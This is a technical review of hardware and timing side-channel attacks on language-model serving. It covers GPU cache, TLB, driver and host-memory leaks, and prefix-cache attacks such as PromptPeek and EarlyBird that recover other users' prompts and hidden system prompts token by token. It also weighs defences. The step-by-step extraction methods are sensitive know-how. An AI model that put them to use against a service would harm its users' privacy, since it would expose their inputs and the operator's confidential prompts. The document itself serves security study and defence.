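It is easy to estimate how often guessing would get an attribute right, but the 87.3 percent for output tokens is harder to judge. SparLeak chooses from a set of candidate tokens that is smaller than the model's vocabulary. The observer builds this set from the training responses for the same kind of task. This makes the problem easier, but SparLeak can never recover a token that did not occur in those responses. It could get 87 percent of a response right and still miss the unusual name or number that made the response sensitive.

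Text is also predictable, because answers to similar questions share stock phrases, and common words and punctuation make up much of any response. One useful baseline for this predictability would be to run the same classifier, with the same candidate set, on memory records from other responses. This would keep what the classifier had learned about typical answers but remove the link between the records and the text. A stricter baseline would be a language model that predicts each token from the correct preceding ones, restricted to the same candidates. Chen and colleagues examine the effect of the candidate set in supplementary experiments but don't subtract it from the headline figure.

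The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If a method without memory records gets a share $B$ of the tokens right and the attack gets a share $A$, the records remove a fraction

$$\frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

of the errors. With $A = 0.873$, that fraction is 75 percent if the baseline is 0.5, but only 37 percent if it is 0.8.

In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much leaked tokens helped a language model reconstruct prompts in a related attack. Given the leaked tokens and the recovered response, the model produced prompts with a character-level similarity of 76.2 percent to the originals. Given only the response, it still reached 55.2 percent. On their test of whether the meaning had leaked, the success rate was 99.7 percent with the leaked tokens and 95.8 percent without them. The tokens mainly improved the exact wording, because the response already revealed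 most of the meaning.

### Embedding lookups and expert routing

Gao and colleagues exploited the first step of inference, in which the model looks up each token's row in the embedding table. Many programs for running models on personal computers do this on the main processor even when a GPU does the rest. A spy on the same machine can open the model file, share the table's memory with the victim and check which rows have recently entered the processor's cache. Each row belongs to one token, so the leak is more direct than SparLeak's, which depends on a learned link between patterns and words. Against llama.cpp, the recovered responses had a character-level similarity to the originals of 94.8 percent, and the recovered prompts 82.7 percent. Prompts are harder to recover because the program looks up their tokens together, which loses their order. For prompts of around 200 tokens, similarity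 fell to about a third. The attack failed against Hugging Face's Transformers library running with a GPU, because the GPU does the lookup. Preventing programs from sharing the model file's memory slowed loading in llama.cpp by 17 percent and increased memory use by nearly 32 percent when several copies of the model ran.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, attacked mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, or experts. Their main target, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, uses 6 of 64 experts per token in each layer. On an NVIDIA A6000, they used a TLB signal to identify which experts had run, and from this recovered 82.5 percent of response tokens. Their datasets contained roughly 18,000 to 40,000 different output tokens, which made the task much harder than choosing from a small candidate set. Success dropped from 93.6 to 67.8 percent when the classifier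 was trained on medical answers and tested on general ones, even with perfect knowledge of the experts. With three other workloads on the GPU, the share of experts identified correctly fell from 94.3 to 68.3 percent. For prompts, they identified the right illness out of 116 in 99.9 percent of short queries built from known templates, but in only 56.5 percent of short free-form ones. SparLeak's results may also benefit from its use of templated health queries. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 picks experts with a fixed function of the token's identity, which would tie experts to words more directly than a choice that depends on context.

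Models that skip individual inactive neurons also leak text. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, monitored 100 neurons in the first layer of such models and reconstructed prompts and responses almost word for word. Their observer controls the host of a protected virtual machine, a far stronger position than a co-tenant's. The attack also relies on context, because it tests candidate tokens in order of the probability the model assigns them.

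### Hiding the access pattern

Chen and colleagues tested a defence in which the server replaces a fixed share of the tokens the model has selected with random ones. The table shows the effect on LLaMA3-8B with the finance data. Attack success is the average of the two attacks' success rates, and ROUGE measures how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers.

| Selected tokens replaced | Attack success | ROUGE |
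|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 84.9% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 79.9% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 72.7% | 0.16 |

Replacing 30 percent of the tokens cut attack success by less than a fifth but answer quality by two thirds. Qwen3-8B's answers lost less quality, with ROUGE falling from 0.42 to 0.26, but the attack still succeeded 76 percent of the time. A service using this defence would lose its customers to poor answers before it stopped the leak. One likely reason is that the prefill signal adds up accesses over all the query's tokens. Random replacements spread their accesses thinly over the pages, so the pages related to the query still stand out.

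Replacement harms the answers because it discards tokens the model needs. A server could instead keep every selected token and fetch some extra ones without using them. These dummy accesses don't change the answer, but they use memory bandwidth, which sparse attention is largely meant to save. Padding goes further by making the model read the same number of pages, or follow a fixed schedule of pages, whatever the text. Hiding the choice completely would require reading every page at every step, which could mean reading up to ten times as much of the cache for a model that selects 10 percent of its tokens. Chen and colleagues discuss dummy accesses and padding but report no measurements of either.

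Operators can also hinder the spy by restricting precise timers and profiling tools, or by watching for programs that repeatedly probe memory. Restricting timers should affect decoding more than prefill, because Invalidate+Compare, the technique SparLeak uses on the L2 cache, was designed to work without a timer. Restricting the Nsight profiler would not be enough either, since the spy can distinguish prefill from decoding using its own measurements.

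Partitioning removes the contention itself, provided it covers every component that the programs share. Under MPS, which lets programs run on a GPU simultaneously, programs would still share the processors' load/store units even if the L2 cache and the TLB were divided. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) used contention in those units to send data between two cooperating processes at up to 44 megabits per second on an H100. Their channel needs neither the L2 cache nor the TLB, though they did not use it to extract prompts.

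MIG gives each instance a separate L2 cache, which would prevent SparLeak's prefill method from working across instances. However, the instances still share the last-level TLB, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues found other signals that cross partitions. An operator can avoid sharing either component that SparLeak uses by giving the language-model server a whole GPU, but then pays for any capacity the server leaves idle.

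## Signals that cross GPU partitions and separate GPUs (PAGE404 and the host-memory channel)

Tenants with separate MIG instances or separate GPUs may still share components that SparLeak did not use, such as the GPU driver, the chip's power supply and the host computer's memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that signals in several of these components cross MIG partitions or pass between separate GPUs.

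The easiest result to demonstrate with these signals is a covert channel between two cooperating programs. A covert channel matters if malicious code can already read secret data but has no network connection to send it over. It doesn't show that an ordinary victim leaks anything. By observing a victim that doesn't cooperate, a spy might identify the language model, estimate the length of its prompts and responses, or recover their text. PAGE404 and the other main attacks on separated hardware revealed a program's identity or the length of text, but not the text itself. SparLeak did recover text, but on an unpartitioned GPU.

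### Page migration on the GH200

PAGE404, which Nazaraliyev and colleagues published in October 2026, works on NVIDIA's GH200. The GH200's GPU can read host memory directly, but more slowly than its own memory, so the hardware counts how often the GPU accesses each 2 MB region of host memory. When a count reaches 256, the hardware alerts the driver, which moves the most recently accessed 64 KB page in that region to GPU memory. A program can tell that its page has moved because its next access to that page is faster.

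The GH200 has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and all MIG instances share them. A region's physical address determines which set it uses. When a set is full, a new region takes over another region's counter, usually the least recently used one, and the displaced region's count has to start again from zero.

Two colluding programs in different instances can use this to communicate. The receiver accesses one of its own pages almost 256 times, pauses, and then makes the remaining accesses. To send a 1, the sender accesses enough other regions during the pause to displace the receiver's counter, so the page stays where it is. To send a 0, the sender does nothing and the page moves. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5 percent error rate, or 15,500 with an error rate of about 5 percent when the programs used two sets of counters at once.

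A spy can also use the counters against an uncooperative victim, but only if the victim's GPU program keeps data in ordinary host memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues had to modify their ten test programs to keep data there, and the spy could then tell the programs apart about 94 percent of the time.

Their other signal comes from the driver and doesn't require the victim to use host memory. After a count reaches 256, the page moves only once the driver has handled the alert. On a quiet machine, the spy can make 20 to 30 more accesses before then. The shared driver may take longer when a neighbour starts a program, launches GPU work or allocates memory, so the spy repeatedly triggers migrations of its own pages and records the delays. A covert channel using these delays carried 8,100 bits per second with 4 percent errors. It worked in only about half of the runs because the programs could not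 fully control how busy the driver was.

### Identifying a model and estimating length

Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the driver delays to distinguish 20 language models. They recorded 100 traces of about 48 seconds for each model and trained classifiers on them. The best classifier was right up to 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. When they trained on traces from one cloud provider's GH200 and tested on traces from another provider's, accuracy fell to 72 percent.

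The models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters. The test across providers also relied on the burst of driver activity while a model loads. A production server may load its model once and then run for weeks, so a spy that arrived later would miss this burst.

To estimate length, Nazaraliyev and colleagues ran 20 short prompts, one at a time, on Google's Gemma 3 1B. Longer texts take longer to process, and a recognisable pattern in the delays marks the end of each run. From the timing of that pattern, the spy estimated the total number of input and output tokens with a mean error of 4.6 tokens. The totals ranged from 23 to 146 tokens, and nearly all the variation came from the responses, since every prompt was 8 to 18 tokens long.

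The error is small partly because the victim model was slow. It took about 40 seconds to produce 128 tokens, or roughly 0.3 seconds each, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.4 seconds. If a server produced 50 tokens per second and the spy's timing was no better, the error would be about 70 tokens. Each trace also ran from the start of the victim's GPU process to its shutdown. A server that stays running between requests may not show so clearly where each one starts and ends, and a server that processes requests in batches would mix their timings.

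NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it did not consider them a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection, because tenants can delay each other through the driver alone. Their argument is stronger on that point, but NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse fits the results. The paper's reviewers wrote that it would have been stronger if the attack had recovered a model's inputs or outputs.

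The counters might allow a finer attack. Pages from different programs can fall within the same 2 MB region and share a counter. A spy with a page in the victim's region could raise the count close to 256, let the victim run, and then see how many more accesses it takes to move the page. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that this can count the victim's accesses to within 5 percent, but they did not try it on a language model. The obvious target would be a model with sparse attention that keeps part of its KV cache in host memory, since its accesses depend on the text.

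### Other leaks between MIG instances

The GH200 is an unusual design, but MIG also leaks on the more common H100. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) found a signal in the L2 cache, even though MIG gives each instance its own part of that cache. The signal comes from memory barriers, which make a GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. Launching a kernel triggers a barrier, and a barrier in one instance slows a particular kind of load instruction in the others. A spy can time that instruction to see when the victim launches kernels.

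Language models launch kernels in distinctive patterns, which differ between prefill and decoding. The spy could therefore identify the model and estimate the number of input and output tokens separately. NVIDIA had presented MIG as protection against cache side channels in its design for trusted execution environments. Gu and colleagues could not test MIG in a trusted execution environment because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for it.

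*Veiled Pathways* (2024) demonstrated channels between MIG instances that use parts of the GPU outside its compute cores, including one based on changes in the memory's clock frequency. MIG tenants also share a power reading. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that an unprivileged program could read the power use of a whole A100 while the victim ran in a MIG instance.

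They used the power readings to estimate users' ages. They tested a mixture-of-experts model that stores a conversation partly in a fixed-size recurrent state and partly in a KV cache. The stored conversation affects which experts process later text, even when that text is public. The choice of experts changes how long the GPU works, and this difference is visible in the power readings.

The mean error in guessing the ages of 60 fictional users was 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 for always guessing the training group's median age. The signal was real but weak, and the conditions favoured the spy. The service let the spy add public text to other users' saved sessions, which a normal service should not allow, and measuring each user took more than five minutes. Fu and colleagues note that, after earlier research on power readings, NVIDIA recommended disabling them on GPUs that use MIG.

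### Links between GPUs

Giving each tenant a whole GPU avoids the problems specific to MIG, but GPUs in the same server may still share connections. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied one such connection, NVLink, on two older NVIDIA GPUs, the P100 and V100. Two programs that transfer data over the same link slow each other down. Colluding programs used these delays to send 70,590 bits per second with an error rate of 4.78 percent.

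A spy that combined the delays with NVIDIA's traffic counters could also tell apart 18 scientific and machine-learning programs, with an F1 score (which reflects both missed and false identifications) of up to 97.8 percent. None of the programs was a large language model, and the study did not estimate text length or recover text.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the traffic counters in one virtual machine reflected activity in another, even though the two were not communicating. The spy used them to identify which of 50 animated characters the other machine was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6 percent. The researchers ran both virtual machines inside a single rented Google Cloud instance, so the test did not involve two separate cloud customers.

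### A shared path to host memory

GPUs without an NVLink connection can still affect each other through the host's memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes to a group of memory chips. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a spy using one GPU can detect another GPU writing to host memory.

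When a GPU writes to host memory, a component called the IOMMU translates the addresses and restricts the GPU to memory it may use. The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache. If the writes spread over many pages, the IOMMU has to look up more translations in tables stored in host memory. These lookups appear to compete with other traffic at the memory controller. The spy repeatedly times reads of its own buffer in host memory. These reads slow down when the other GPU writes to many pages.

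Song and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. At a fixed rate of 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large region delayed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes that reused a small region had little effect. The signal disappeared when they switched off the IOMMU and returned when they switched it back on. On a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller, the victim delayed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones.

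The spy needs no administrator rights, and the signal also crosses containers. As a slow covert channel, it let two colluding programs send 512 bits without an error at 20 bits per second, though repeat tests at that speed had 1 to 2 percent errors. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds.

### Response length and refusals

Song and colleagues attacked language models running with CPU offloading. When a model doesn't fit on the GPU, offloading keeps some of its data in host memory and moves data back and forth during generation. The spy's reads slow down when the model starts generating and recover when it stops. Longer responses take more time to generate, so the spy learns how time relates to length from one run of the victim and uses this to estimate the length of a new response.

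When the researchers fixed the output lengths in advance, the spy's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 with the true lengths, across five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the spy had ranked every response correctly by length. When responses could end naturally, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Rank correlation doesn't measure error in tokens, so these results can't be compared directly with PAGE404's error of 4.6 tokens.

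They also cover only runs in which the spy could tell where each request began and ended. For the three larger models, it could do so in six of nine runs. Requests had to be at least a couple of seconds apart, because the spy merged those separated by a second or less. The host's memory also had to be busy, although the spy could create that load itself. When the task was only to sort responses into short, medium and long, for most models the attack did no better than a crude measure of how active the victim was.

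Song and colleagues used the same timing to infer whether a model had refused a request, assuming that its refusals are shorter than its answers. A spy who correctly detected a refusal would learn that someone had made a request the model treated as forbidden, but not what they had asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for refused and answered requests. Guessing would score 50 percent.

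| Model | Result for refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.5% in one run with 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% and 82% in two runs; a third failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chance level in one run; two others failed |
| Mistral-7B | No usable signal, because it rarely refused |

The best result comes from the smallest model. Llama's refusals were much shorter than its answers, as the attack assumes, but the attack was still unreliable because the spy often misjudged where requests began and ended.

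### The role of CPU offloading

The length attack's success depends heavily on the type of offloading. It worked against SGLang, with a rank correlation of 0.996, when the server kept some of the model's weights in host memory. That server wrote about 6 GB per second to host memory almost continuously. It generated only about three tokens per second, which is too slow for most chat services.

Song and colleagues found no leak from vLLM with LMCache, software that moves KV cache blocks to host memory. In four configurations, the spy could not tell whether the model was active. One likely reason is that this set-up writes to host memory in short bursts, so its average traffic is low. In a separate test with artificial traffic, they found no signal when traffic averaged less than about 2 GB per second. This threshold probably varies between machines, because on another computer they detected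 a small model that wrote less than 1 GB per second. They tested SGLang and vLLM on different machines, so the pattern of writes may not explain the difference between their results. Still, the results suggest that storing a KV cache in host memory does not by itself expose a service to this attack.

The table compares what the four main attacks achieved.

| Study | Hardware boundary | Covert channel | Program identified | Length estimated | Text recovered |
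|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | MIG instances on a GH200 | 8,500 bits/s, 1.5% errors | 20 language models, up to 94% | Mean error of 4.6 tokens | No |
| Gu and colleagues | MIG instances on an H100 | Yes | Language models | Input and output tokens | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPUs joined by NVLink | 70,590 bits/s, 4.78% errors | 18 programs, no large language models | No | No |
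| Song and colleagues | GPUs sharing a memory controller | 20 bits/s, 0 to 2% errors | No | Output length, when requests were separable | No |

### Separating the remaining components

To stop PAGE404, NVIDIA would have to divide the counters among MIG instances and prevent one tenant's work from delaying the driver's response to another's. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. Nazaraliyev and colleagues add that even with separate drivers, the delays might reappear in the software that coordinates them.

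Blocking access to NVIDIA's traffic counters would stop the NVBleed attack between virtual machines, which depends on those counters. It would not be enough to protect users who share a link within one machine, where Zhang and colleagues could still identify the animated characters from timing alone with an F1 score above 83 percent.

An operator can nearly eliminate the host-memory signal by placing tenants who don't trust each other on different memory controllers. However, this limits where each job can run, and Song and colleagues did not measure the effect of that restriction. They also tested a defence in which the victim always writes to a 256 MiB region. This reduced a spy's accuracy in telling a small region from a large one from 96 to 47 percent, no better than chance. But the length and refusal attacks rely on how long the writing lasts. To hide that, the server would have to keep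 writing after each response ended, using memory bandwidth even when it had no requests to process.

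## Guessing another customer's prompt from response delays (PromptPeek and EarlyBird)

A customer can learn what other people have sent to a language-model service without running any program on the provider's machines. The customer guesses how someone else's prompt begins, sends the guess and works out from the server's behaviour whether that text was already in the prefix cache. Three research groups published such attacks, named PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, in 2024 and 2025.

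### How a delay confirms a guess

During prefill, the server computes keys and values for every prompt token that it can't find in the cache. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the time this takes. (They are a different group from the one behind the host-memory study.) A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, one uncached token takes at least

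$$t_{\text{miss}} \approx \frac{2 \times 7 \times 10^{9}}{312 \times 10^{12}} \text{ s} \approx 0.045 \text{ ms}$$

If the token is in the cache, the server only has to read about half a megabyte from memory, which takes about 0.00035 milliseconds. Processing an uncached token takes an estimated 0.45 milliseconds for a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter. A cache hit therefore saves nearly all of a token's prefill time, but this is less than half a millisecond per token, and delays on a real server vary by more than that.

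Prefix matching also makes the search for the text much shorter. With $V$ possible tokens and a prompt of $L$ tokens, an observer guessing the whole prompt at once must choose among $V^L$ options. If the observer can confirm each token before guessing the next, they need at most $V \times L$ guesses. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 2 million instead of $10^{100}$. Using a language model to rank the likely next tokens reduces the number much further.

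### PromptPeek: the order of the queue

*I Know What You Asked*, a paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, describes an attack called PromptPeek. The attack uses the order in which SGLang answers waiting requests, rather than measuring small delays. At the time, SGLang by default served the request with the longest cached prefix first.

Suppose the observer already knows the first $n$ tokens of a victim's prompt. To find the next one, PromptPeek goes through these steps:

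1. A language model on the observer's own computer proposes likely next tokens. It must split text into tokens in the same way as the target model, and providers usually publish how theirs does this. The observer also picks a very unlikely token to use in dummy requests.
2. The observer sends enough dummy requests to fill the server's current batch and start a queue, then the candidates, then more dummies. Each request asks for only one token of output.
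3. SGLang sorts the queue. The dummies match $n+1$ cached tokens, because the first dummies have just entered the cache. A correct candidate also matches $n+1$, because the victim's prompt is there. Wrong candidates match only $n$.
4. Requests with equal matches keep their order of arrival, so a correct candidate's answer arrives between the two groups of dummies, and the wrong candidates' answers arrive last. The observer adds the correct token to the known text and starts again.

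The order reveals a match of one extra token even if the time saved is too small to measure. A server that handled requests strictly in order of arrival would not give this signal.

The observer also needs to know whether the victim's prompt is still in the cache. PromptPeek checks this by retesting one of its earlier wrong guesses. SGLang discards the least recently used entries first, so if that guess is gone, the victim's older prompt is probably gone too. The observer cannot choose whose prompt to recover, but a prompt may contain a name or account number that identifies its sender.

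Wu and colleagues tested observers with three levels of knowledge about the prompt. The first knows nothing about it. The second knows an application's template and wants to find out what another user typed into it. The third is a customer of a service that adds a secret template to each request, and knows the input and output but wants to find out the template.

The attack targeted Llama2-13B, running on SGLang with one 80 GB A100 and a limit of 16 requests at a time. The table gives the average number of candidate requests per recovered token, measured with a single simulated victim and one candidate sent at a time.

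| Prompts | Fully recovered, nothing known | Requests per token, nothing known | Requests per token, template known | Requests per token, input known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates from a prompt marketplace | 56 of 180 | 212 | 132 | 59 |
| Role descriptions | 120 of 153 | 126 | 68 | 21 |
| Task instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 172 | 50 | 18 |

Wu and colleagues report that PromptPeek's average success rate was 95 percent when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, 99 percent when the attacker knew its template and 98 percent when the attacker knew its input. These rates count partial recovery as success. Without prior knowledge, PromptPeek fully recovered fewer than a third of the marketplace prompts, which contained many emojis, typos and odd symbols.

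The known-template setting poses the greatest risk to users. One template was a request for an exercise and diet plan based on the user's gender, age, weight and height. PromptPeek recovered all four ("male", "35", "90kg" and "5 feet 9 inches") with 60 requests. However, the request counts exclude dummy requests. With a batch limit of 16, the attack needs at least 17 dummies on each side of the candidates, so sending 60 guesses one at a time would add about 2,000 requests. Sending candidates in groups would reduce that number.

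The number of guesses per token also varies widely around the average. More than 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, and a few rare ones account for most of the total. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Words such as "how" and "the" are easy to guess, while nouns and words tied to a user's secret tend to be the hardest. The attack can't skip a token, so the recovery stops at the first one it fails to guess.

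In a separate load test, each simulated user sent 40 general chat prompts every three hours. The average length of recovered text was stable up to about 200 users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users, it fell because new requests pushed the target out of memory before the attack had finished. Cutting the GPU's usable memory to less than 70 GB also shortened the recovered text.

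Llama3-8B's cache takes less memory per token, which left more room for guesses. PromptPeek fully recovered all 153 role descriptions from this model in every setting. It needed 306 requests per token when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, 148 when the attacker knew the template and 35 when the attacker knew the input.

### EarlyBird: repeated timings

Later papers call the attack by Song, Pang and colleagues EarlyBird. It measures the time to first token directly, so it doesn't depend on how the server orders its queue. Its main target is a chatbot's hidden system prompt. The observer first sends the chatbot an ordinary message, which makes the server cache the system prompt. The observer then sends a guess at the prompt's opening straight to the underlying model and times the reply.

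Targeting the system prompt also lets the observer repeat a guess without hitting the cached copy of the first attempt. The observer can clear the cache with unrelated requests, load the system prompt again and repeat the measurement. This would not work on another customer's one-off message, because clearing the cache would delete the message too. EarlyBird's prompt-recovery results therefore apply more to system prompts than to private conversations.

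For each guess, EarlyBird also times a prompt that ends in a rare token and will almost certainly miss the cache. It subtracts one delay from the other to remove slow changes in the server's speed, then uses a single threshold to separate hits from misses. With one comparison, the classifier detected 88 percent of hits and mistook 10 percent of misses for hits. With ten comparisons, it declared a hit if more than five were classified as hits, which detected 99 percent of hits and mistook 0.3 percent of misses for hits. The false-positive rate would have been about 0.015 percent if the errors had been independent, so some of the noise evidently lasted from one measurement to the next and made repetition less effective.

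The full attack ran over a local network against SGLang 0.3.0, which served a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B on two A100s. Song and colleagues describe no background traffic from other customers. They trained a smaller model to predict the next token, using a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts after setting aside 200 as targets. The attack stopped after 80 wrong guesses at any one position.

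The reported success rate is 89.0 percent, with 111.46 requests per recovered token. This request count matches an average of 5.57 guesses per token, with each guess and its comparison prompt timed ten times, since $5.57 \times 10 \times 2 = 111.4$. It therefore appears to leave out the requests that clear and reload the cache.

The 89 percent is not the share of prompts that the attack recovered in full. EarlyBird recovered an average of 11.58 tokens for the 100 most successful of the 200 targets, and 17.9 tokens for the best 50. The longest recovered text was 81 tokens. Most results were short openings that described the assistant's role. The timing classifier was seldom wrong, so Song and colleagues attribute the short recoveries mainly to the predictor, which they trained for only a few hours.

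### InputSnatch: filling in a known form

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, attacked a server that matches whole blocks. It ran LLaMA-2 70B on eight GPUs, using vLLM 0.6.2 with 16-token blocks. The victim was a simulated medical service that filled a fixed template with six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and the type of advice wanted.

The observer knows the template and recovers its fields in order. To test an age, the observer fills it in and puts random text in the later fields. If the age is right, the server finds more blocks in the cache and answers sooner, so the observer keeps that age and moves on to gender. If a guess fails, the observer tries a different value, which avoids hits on the observer's own earlier requests. The template pads the disease and symptom fields to a fixed length, which helps the observer by making later fields begin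 at a predictable place.

Zheng and colleagues found that prefill time was roughly proportional to $(n-k)\,n$, where $n$ is the prompt's length and $k$ is the number of tokens already in the cache. After 600 sample measurements, the best classifier identified the exact number of matched blocks in about 87 percent of tests. It correctly determined whether a whole field had matched in at least 97 percent, because most errors were off by a single block and fields usually span several.

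The observer learned likely field values from about 16,000 records based on real conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers tested several ways of choosing guesses, both without practical limits and with limits of five minutes per attack, 5,000 requests per minute and 250,000 tokens of cache memory.

| How the observer chose guesses | Limits | Disease recovered | Whole input recovered | Average attempts per prompt |
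|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of individual words | No | 67.5% | 49.0% | 502,720 |
| Probabilities of individual words | Yes | 62.0% | 9.5% | 2,247 |
| Links between fields | No | 59.0% | 26.5% | 2,904 |
| Links between fields | Yes | 54.0% | 12.5% | 1,086 |
| Random choice from known values | Yes | 45.5% | 8.0% | 1,350 |

Zheng and colleagues count attempts per prompt and don't report requests per token. Even random guessing found the disease in nearly half of the tests, so much of the success came from knowing the template and a list of plausible diseases. Symptoms were much harder to recover, and under the limits no method got them exactly right in more than 13.5 percent of cases.

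### Figures that later papers report differently

Later papers often misquote these results. For example, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, report that PromptPeek has success rates of 95 to 99 percent and needs 148 to 306 requests per token. Those success rates come from the test on Llama2-13B, where PromptPeek needed 18 to 212 requests per token. The range of 148 to 306 comes from the separate test on Llama3-8B.

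Chu and colleagues also give 112.72 requests per token for EarlyBird, close to the 111.46 in the EarlyBird paper. For InputSnatch, they quote success rates of 43 to 100 percent across 13 areas of law, but those rates come from an attack on a semantic cache, not the KV cache. A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns them when a new question is similar enough.

Addagada describes PromptPeek as comparing patterns of delays across a list of known prompts, but the original attack recovers unknown text token by token from the order of replies. Addagada's 100 percent success rates for all three attacks come from simulations built so that an undefended cache leaks. The rates served to check the simulation and don't show how well the attacks work in practice.

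### Why large blocks protect free text better than forms

Because vLLM reuses only whole blocks, an observer gets no signal until every token in a block is right. With 100,000 possible tokens, a 16-token block has

$$(10^5)^{16} = 10^{80}$$

possible contents, far too many for blind guessing. Addagada concluded in August 2026 that EarlyBird would fail to recover free text from vLLM 0.26.0 for this reason. That version uses 16-token blocks by default and no longer accepts blocks of one token. The conclusion rests on the size of the search, since Addagada didn't run the attack against it.

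An attacker can also do better than blind guessing, because a language model can predict much of ordinary text. If the model's first choice is right half the time, it will get 16 tokens in a row about once in 65,000 tries. If it is right 90 percent of the time, it will succeed more than once in six tries. An attacker could therefore still recover stock phrases when blocks are large, but an unusual name would usually stop the attack. This is consistent with simulations by Song and colleagues, in which recovery fell as the minimum match rose from one token to four.

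The contents of a form are easier to guess because the observer already knows most of the block. If the only unknown is a four-digit number in a fixed sentence, there are $10^4$ options, whatever the block size. At 5,000 requests per minute, the limit in the InputSnatch tests, trying them all would take two minutes. An eight-digit account number has $10^8$ options, which would take about two weeks at that rate, but Addagada notes that knowing the branch or issuer can reduce the number of options to between $10^4$ and $10^6$.

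In principle, checking one value takes only one request. An observer with a list of account numbers could test each one and learn which customers the service had recently handled. The fact that someone asked about a particular account, patient or company may be sensitive, even though the observer learns no new text.

How exposed a field is depends on its position and the text around it. The observer must know or guess everything else in the block, so a four-digit and a six-digit unknown in the same block give $10^{10}$ combinations. Everything before the block must match too, so a user's name or a random request number near the start of the prompt would prevent a match. A secret in a final, partly filled block gives no signal until generated text fills the block, and the observer then has to guess that text as well.

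The observer must also trade the number of guesses against the strength of the signal. A correct guess also matches any fixed text after the field, so sending more of that text saves more time. But every wrong guess leaves its own copy of the text in the cache. In a cache with room for 250,000 tokens, 10,000 guesses could store only 25 tokens each, enough for one new block. Song and colleagues estimate that one block saves about 0.7 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 milliseconds on the 70-billion-parameter one. Testing a short list of likely values is therefore more practical than trying every possible number, especially since the observer can't simply repeat a guess to average out the noise.

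On a current vLLM server with an unsalted, shared cache, the most exposed secrets are those that have few plausible values and appear in a predictable place, such as ages, dates, diagnoses from a menu and partly known account numbers. Long random passwords and access keys remain impractical to guess, even when the attacker knows the template. Addagada considers free-form chat comparatively safe and worries more about coding assistants and software agents, whose long shared prefixes may contain confidential code or instructions.

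### Reused documents in retrieval systems

Many services search a document collection and insert relevant passages into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Personal text often comes before the passages, so a prefix cache can't reuse the passages' keys and values for another user. LMCache can reuse them wherever the passages appear in the prompt, but it recomputes some because they depend on the text before them.

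*Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack on this kind of reuse. It first shows why the older attacks fail here. An ordinary prefix cache saved 17.68 milliseconds on a 300-token document when the attacker correctly guessed the text before it, but only 0.06 milliseconds, too little to distinguish from noise, when the guess was wrong.

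With a prefix cache, a customer sees the delay shrink as more of the opening matches. Sun and colleagues instead found that LMCache's delay rose in steps with the length of the reused text. For a text of $L$ tokens, it was roughly

$$T \approx T_0 + 38.6 \left\lfloor \frac{L}{256} \right\rfloor + 0.13\,(L \bmod 256) \text{ ms}$$

where $T_0$ is a fixed delay. Each complete 256-token chunk adds 38.6 milliseconds, and each leftover token adds 0.13. From the delay, they could estimate length to within about 30 tokens.

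Sun and colleagues' attack, SpliceLeak, recovers words by starting just before the shared document and working backwards. The observer sends padding, a guessed token and the document. They say that if the token matches the one before the document in the victim's prompt, the server has less to recompute and answers sooner. This would let an observer reach text near the end of a long private passage without recovering what came before, which a prefix attack can't do because it has to start at the beginning of the prompt.

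They tested this on vLLM with LMCache, using Qwen2.5-7B on a machine with four A40 GPUs and light simulated traffic from other users. In 65 tasks, the attack recovered all ten target tokens with 63 requests per token. A correct guess reduced the delay by a median of about 104 milliseconds. But the researchers gave the attack 21 candidates for each token, always including the right one, and timed each candidate three times. The test therefore measured how clear the timing signal was, but not how often an observer would think of the right token unaided.

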